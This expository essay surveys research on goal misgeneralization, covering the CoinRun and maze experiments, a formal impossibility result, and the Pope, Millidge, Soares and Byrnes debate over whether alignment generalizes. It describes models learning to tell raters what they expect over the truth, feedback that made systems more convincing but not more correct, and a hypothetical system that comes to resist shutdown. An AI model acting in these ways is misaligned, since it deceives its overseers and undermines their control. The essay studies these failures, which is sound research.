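Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem formally. Suppose developers train an agent in a set of situations *S* and reward it according to a score *U*. Training is ambiguous between *U* and another score *V* if

Π(*U*, *σ*) = Π(*V*, *σ*) for every situation *σ* in *S*

where Π(*U*, *σ*) is the set of all ways of acting that earn the highest expected score under *U* in situation *σ*. The two goals diverge substantially if, in some situation, everything that is best for *V* does very badly on *U*.

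A corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right, can show this. The agent starts on square 2 and has three moves. *U* gives one point for reaching a coin, and *V* gives one point for reaching the right end. During training, the coin is always on square 4.

| Coin's position | Agent's moves | Score under *U* | Score under *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 4 (training) | Right, right | 1 | 1 |
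| Square 0 (new) | Left, left | 1 | 0 |
| Square 0 (new) | Right, right | 0 | 1 |

If the coin is always on square 4 during training, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that always goes right earn the same reward, however long they train. If the developers put the coin on square 0 in 2 per cent of training runs, an agent that always goes right earns 0.98 points on average instead of 1, so seeking the coin has a slight advantage in training.

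Friedl and colleagues prove that if training is ambiguous in this way, and the method could produce any agent that does well in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely they are to favour the wrong one.

The same problem affects honesty. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer, and every label is right. The model could learn to give either the correct answer or the answer the engineer would give. These differ only for code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer instead makes predictable mistakes during training, predicting the engineer's answer earns more reward than telling the truth, and Friedl and colleagues prove that a fully capable agent will then predict the engineer's answer.

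The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these two failures goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization. Goal misspecification occurs when developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, as with the mistaken labels. In one experiment the report describes, feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Goal misgeneralization can happen even if every reward is right.

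### Coins, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues, who ran the cheese experiment, also trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent could still play the game well, but it usually ran past the coin it had been rewarded for reaching and went to the end of the level.

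The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because some coins lie in the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from a weak preference for coins.

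Even the description "wants to reach the end" was too simple, because two components of Langosco and colleagues' agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. One component chose moves and the other estimated future reward. The estimate was highest at the wall where the coin had always been, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to it. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials, leaving the place where the estimate was highest.

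In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

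More varied training often helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved Langosco and colleagues' results. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) report that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level then found them anywhere in it. But agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until it had appeared in quite a large region of the maze during training.

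The coin and cheese experimenters knew which two features to separate, but developers who don't realize that a model might confuse being honest with sounding honest won't know to include cases where the two differ. However, the agents in those experiments learned only from images and rewards and began with no concept of a coin. A language model starts with a concept of honesty, which may make the intended goal easier to learn, though the cheese network shows that having the concept isn't enough.

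### Which goal an agent acquires

Two studies from 2026 examine what determines which goal a model learns when its training fits several. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 small networks to reach objects in mazes. The goal was an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the networks on a new goal. They tested each network in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

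Training did not require these choices to follow any pattern, but they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each network and assumed that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

For the 108 networks trained without other objects in the maze, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The networks therefore had something like stable preferences in situations they had not encountered in training. This is evidence that goals generalize, but the preferences were often not only for the latest training goal.

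Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. The objects and training differed, so neither result can safely be used to predict what another agent will pursue.

Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's score is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the goal object's score towards a fixed level by increasing the values of its colour and shape. Suppose for simplicity that all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at 0, and the fixed level is 4. Training on a red cross then gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a black cross, its shape already contributes 2 points, so training adds only 1 each to "black" and "cross".

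| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After both stages, a red cross scores 5 and a black cross scores 4. The formula predicts that the agent will go to the red cross first about 73 per cent of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only black crosses. The two objects never appeared together, so training never corrected this preference.

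The full model allows for some features being easier to learn than others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to networks trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of networks trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. They tested only small vision networks in one kind of maze, with one training run for each sequence of goals. Language models also go through several stages of training, but early influences don't always last. For example, OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AI had no consistent effect on a model's work as an agent after later training.

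In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, chosen at random. Alice answered correctly when the question carried the tag A and refused when it carried the tag B. Bob did the reverse. The questions themselves were identical.

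The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with tag A. Accuracy on these questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, but accuracy on the same questions with tag B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The model still had the ability to answer them, but reinforcement learning had made it answer as Alice, who refused questions with tag B.

If a model is a mixture of such characters with weights *wᵢ*, and character *i* earns an average reward *rᵢ* in training, the mixture earns

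*R* = Σ *wᵢrᵢ*

Training increases *R* by moving weight to the characters that receive the most reward, regardless of what those characters do in other situations. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if two characters tie for the highest reward while others receive less, the one that starts with more weight gains weight relative to the other. In this simplified setting, the outcome of a tie therefore depends on what the model was like before reinforcement learning. This could be one way that documents from earlier training influence which value a model acquires from ambiguous examples.

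The experiment shows that a model can improve at a task in training without improving at it elsewhere. It doesn't show that ordinary models contain anything like the two characters, because the researchers built those into the model.

### A chatbot that designs proteins

In *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope replied to Yudkowsky's argument that AI is almost certain to end humanity. He claimed that new capabilities usually work well with existing alignment methods, meaning methods for giving a system the goals its developers intend. The same year, he discussed a critic's question about a chatbot that learns to design proteins after its developers add biological data, a case that combines a new modality with a new ability. The critic asked whether the training that keeps a chatbot from offending users would also keep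 a biologist-bot from accidentally killing patients.

Pope replied that developers could apply the same kind of training to the biological outputs themselves. If they trained only the model's language, the result would depend on how the model worked. The training might have little effect on a model that never used words to plan its designs. For a model that alternated between written plans and biological sequences, Pope said the effect would depend on whether its words described its sequences correctly. If they did, training that constrained the words would also constrain the sequences. If they didn't, the training wouldn't constrain the sequences, but the model couldn't use its skill at planning in language to design them well.

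Even a correct description can leave out a danger. A model can write that a protein will bind to a receptor on tumour cells, and be right and useful for planning, without mentioning that the protein also damages the heart. If the model doesn't know about the damage, better values won't help. If its internal activity represents the danger but its plan leaves it out, training on language may have nothing to act on. A correct description also constrains the design only if the model acts on what it writes, and models don't always do so. The ship-trading model endorsed its charter but usually broke it.

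Now suppose the words don't describe the sequences. Pope is probably right that this would handicap a model on tasks that need long and varied planning. But a network can become skilled at a narrow task without language, as the small network trained only on mazes did. A protein-designing network could search for sequences that a program estimates will bind strongly, without a written plan. The critic had also asked about accidents, which can happen without any plan to harm anyone.

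There are also cases in between. Separately trained image and language networks match much more closely on broad categories than on the things within them. If the same were true of proteins, a model's verbal descriptions of them might be accurate enough for it to choose the right receptor but too coarse for it to distinguish a safe protein from a toxic variant. The model could then plan well even though its language training didn't cover some of the harm.

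Pope's argument is most convincing for elaborate, deliberate harm, because the more a model relies on language to organize a plan, the more of that plan its language training can influence. Researchers could test this by training a model, in text only, to avoid proteins that cause allergies. They would then measure how accurately it describes its own designs and whether it designs fewer allergenic proteins than an otherwise identical model without that training. If the reduction in allergenic proteins grew as the descriptions became more accurate, that would support Pope.

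### The case that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), argues more broadly that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and children know what they want long before they can get it. The reward models that score a language model's answers during training are often small additions to an existing model, which suggests that judging takes little extra learning once a model understands text. A judge can also be cautious by assuming that anything uncertain is bad, while a system that has to act in the world can't avoid uncertainty so easily.

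Millidge adds that people write about their values constantly, so a model learns them with little extra training as it learns about the world. Millidge also cites the poor performance of AI agents in 2024 as evidence that acting is harder. Agents have improved a great deal since then, which weakens that part of the argument.

The rest supports the claim that models will understand human values at least as well as they understand how to achieve things, but it is much weaker evidence that a model's choices will follow that understanding. Millidge acknowledges not fully understanding how training instils values in an agent, and warns that a powerful system trained directly against a reward model might find outputs that score well but are bad. Checking an output is easier than producing it only when the checker has access to the information that matters. A person can check each step of a short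 proof, but can't tell that a protein is toxic by reading its sequence.

### The case that capabilities generalize further

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects the opposite. He predicts that at some point an AI system will begin to generalize far beyond its training and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its good behaviour will then turn out to have been shallow. He calls this change a "sharp left turn".

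The argument is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking and good planning, because the same logic underlies them all. Soares compares good thinking to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. On this view, good thinking can serve any goal, and no similar well draws a system's goals towards the ones its developers want. Better planning can also undo earlier training. For example, a system that has learned to accept shutdown may recognize that being shut down would prevent it from achieving its other goals.

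Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but it gave people hunger and sexual desire, not a wish to spread their genes. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to pursue reproduction for its own sake.

Pope objects that evolution is a poor guide to machine learning. Evolution could shape only people's drives and how they learn, and it did so in ancestors who had no concept of genetic fitness. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters, acts directly on the network's learned behaviour, and a language model already has a concept of human values during training. This is a good reply to the analogy with evolution, and evidence that concepts transfer across modalities strengthens the reply a little.

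Pope's explanation of misplaced desires is less reassuring. Pope argues that people like ice cream because eating it triggers rewards, so developers can avoid similar desires in an AI by not rewarding it for bad actions. But the CoinRun agent learned to run past the coin even though it was rewarded only for reaching it.

Soares wrote in advance that success at answering moral questions would be little evidence either way, and would presumably say the same of a model that recognizes harm in photographs. Things that might change Soares's mind include a technical understanding of intelligence and systems that pass certain capability levels without a sharp left turn. Soares admits the "inconvenient property" that sceptics may stay unconvinced until it is too late. This makes the prediction hard to test with current models. The formal result and the coin experiments clearly support the claim that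 goals are a free parameter, but there is much less support for the claim that good goals will predictably fail once capabilities leap.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay from Goodfire AI, a company that studies the inner workings of models, gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a sudden leap. Suppose faulty training data teach a model that answers to problems with logarithms usually begin with 2. If the model uses this pattern to design a bridge, its calculations will go wrong, and it can trace the error and stop trusting the pattern. Now suppose another flaw teaches a model to value being nice but also making people dependent on it. If the model notices this second desire, no failed calculation shows that it is an error, so whether the model tries to remove it depends on what it already values.

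This difference between beliefs and values seems real, but it doesn't imply that values must get worse. A model that already wants to be what its developers intended could correct itself in that direction. The essay accepts this but argues that developers must first instil that wish strongly enough to outweigh others. Models trained on beneficial traits resisted bad medical advice, which suggests that good values can be durable too. However, the same durability would preserve a flawed value that training had missed.

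### Where the two sides disagree

In 2022, Ramana Kumar collected nine arguments for the claim that capabilities generalize further and seven against it. Many of them are counterarguments to each other, and the table pairs some of the main ones.

| Question | Capabilities generalize further | Alignment keeps up |
|---|---|---|
| How much must a system learn? | Simple principles underlie intelligence, but not what people want | Alignment needs only a pointer to what the model already knows |
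| What corrects mistakes? | Reality exposes false beliefs but not wrong goals | Training on people's preferences corrects wrong goals |
| What have experiments found? | Agents can keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal | A little fine-tuning makes language models follow instructions |
| Can developers adapt in time? | Methods that suit weak systems will fail after a jump in capabilities | Gradual progress lets developers test and improve their methods |

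The idea of a pointer is closest to the argument from concepts. Kumar's list gives the example of GPT-3, which cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to fine-tune for summarizing text. Fine-tuning was so cheap because the model had already learned most of what a good summary requires. Results on pictures and sound suggest that some of the concepts a pointer could use apply beyond text. But a pointer that takes little training can still point to the wrong concept. If the model has concepts of both "what is true" and "what the rater believes", pointing to either one may take equally little training.

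In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. Byrnes describes scientific progress as a loop of generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. A system that runs this loop by itself will keep creating new technologies, options and ways of thinking, which will take it further and further from its training. It can still use experiments and logic to test whether its ideas are true, but there is no comparable way to check whether its new options are good.

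Optimists often assume that people will take part in every turn of this loop. One point in their favour is that people can have preferences about things nobody can yet do. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI system that learns this preference can apply it to methods nobody has thought of, and can ask when it is unsure. Pessimists doubt that the preference will survive many turns of the loop without supervision.

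Byrnes also offers a closer analogy than evolution, in which a designer called Ev carefully chooses drives for early humans, tests them in Africa and returns 100,000 years later. The drives still work, but they now lead people to enjoy video games and ice cream, and some people take drugs to suppress their hunger. Ev would be surprised, though not necessarily disappointed. Unlike Ev, developers can examine a model's internal activity and intervene while it runs. Byrnes considers this an advantage but remains mostly pessimistic because he expects people to eventually build systems that run the loop without them.

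This explanation accounts for much of the disagreement. Millidge's arguments apply best when a person or a reliable reward model judges each new option, while Soares is concerned with a system that has moved beyond the options anyone has judged. In January 2025, Byrnes thought no public model could run the whole loop to any significant degree. Models now work for much longer without help, so his judgement needs revisiting.

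However, supervision doesn't remove the ambiguity between goals, but gives developers a chance to notice when two goals begin to lead to different actions, if they can tell which action serves which goal. For example, a person who opposes making a super-plague can veto a plan to build one only if the plan, or some test of the genetic sequence, reveals what it would make.
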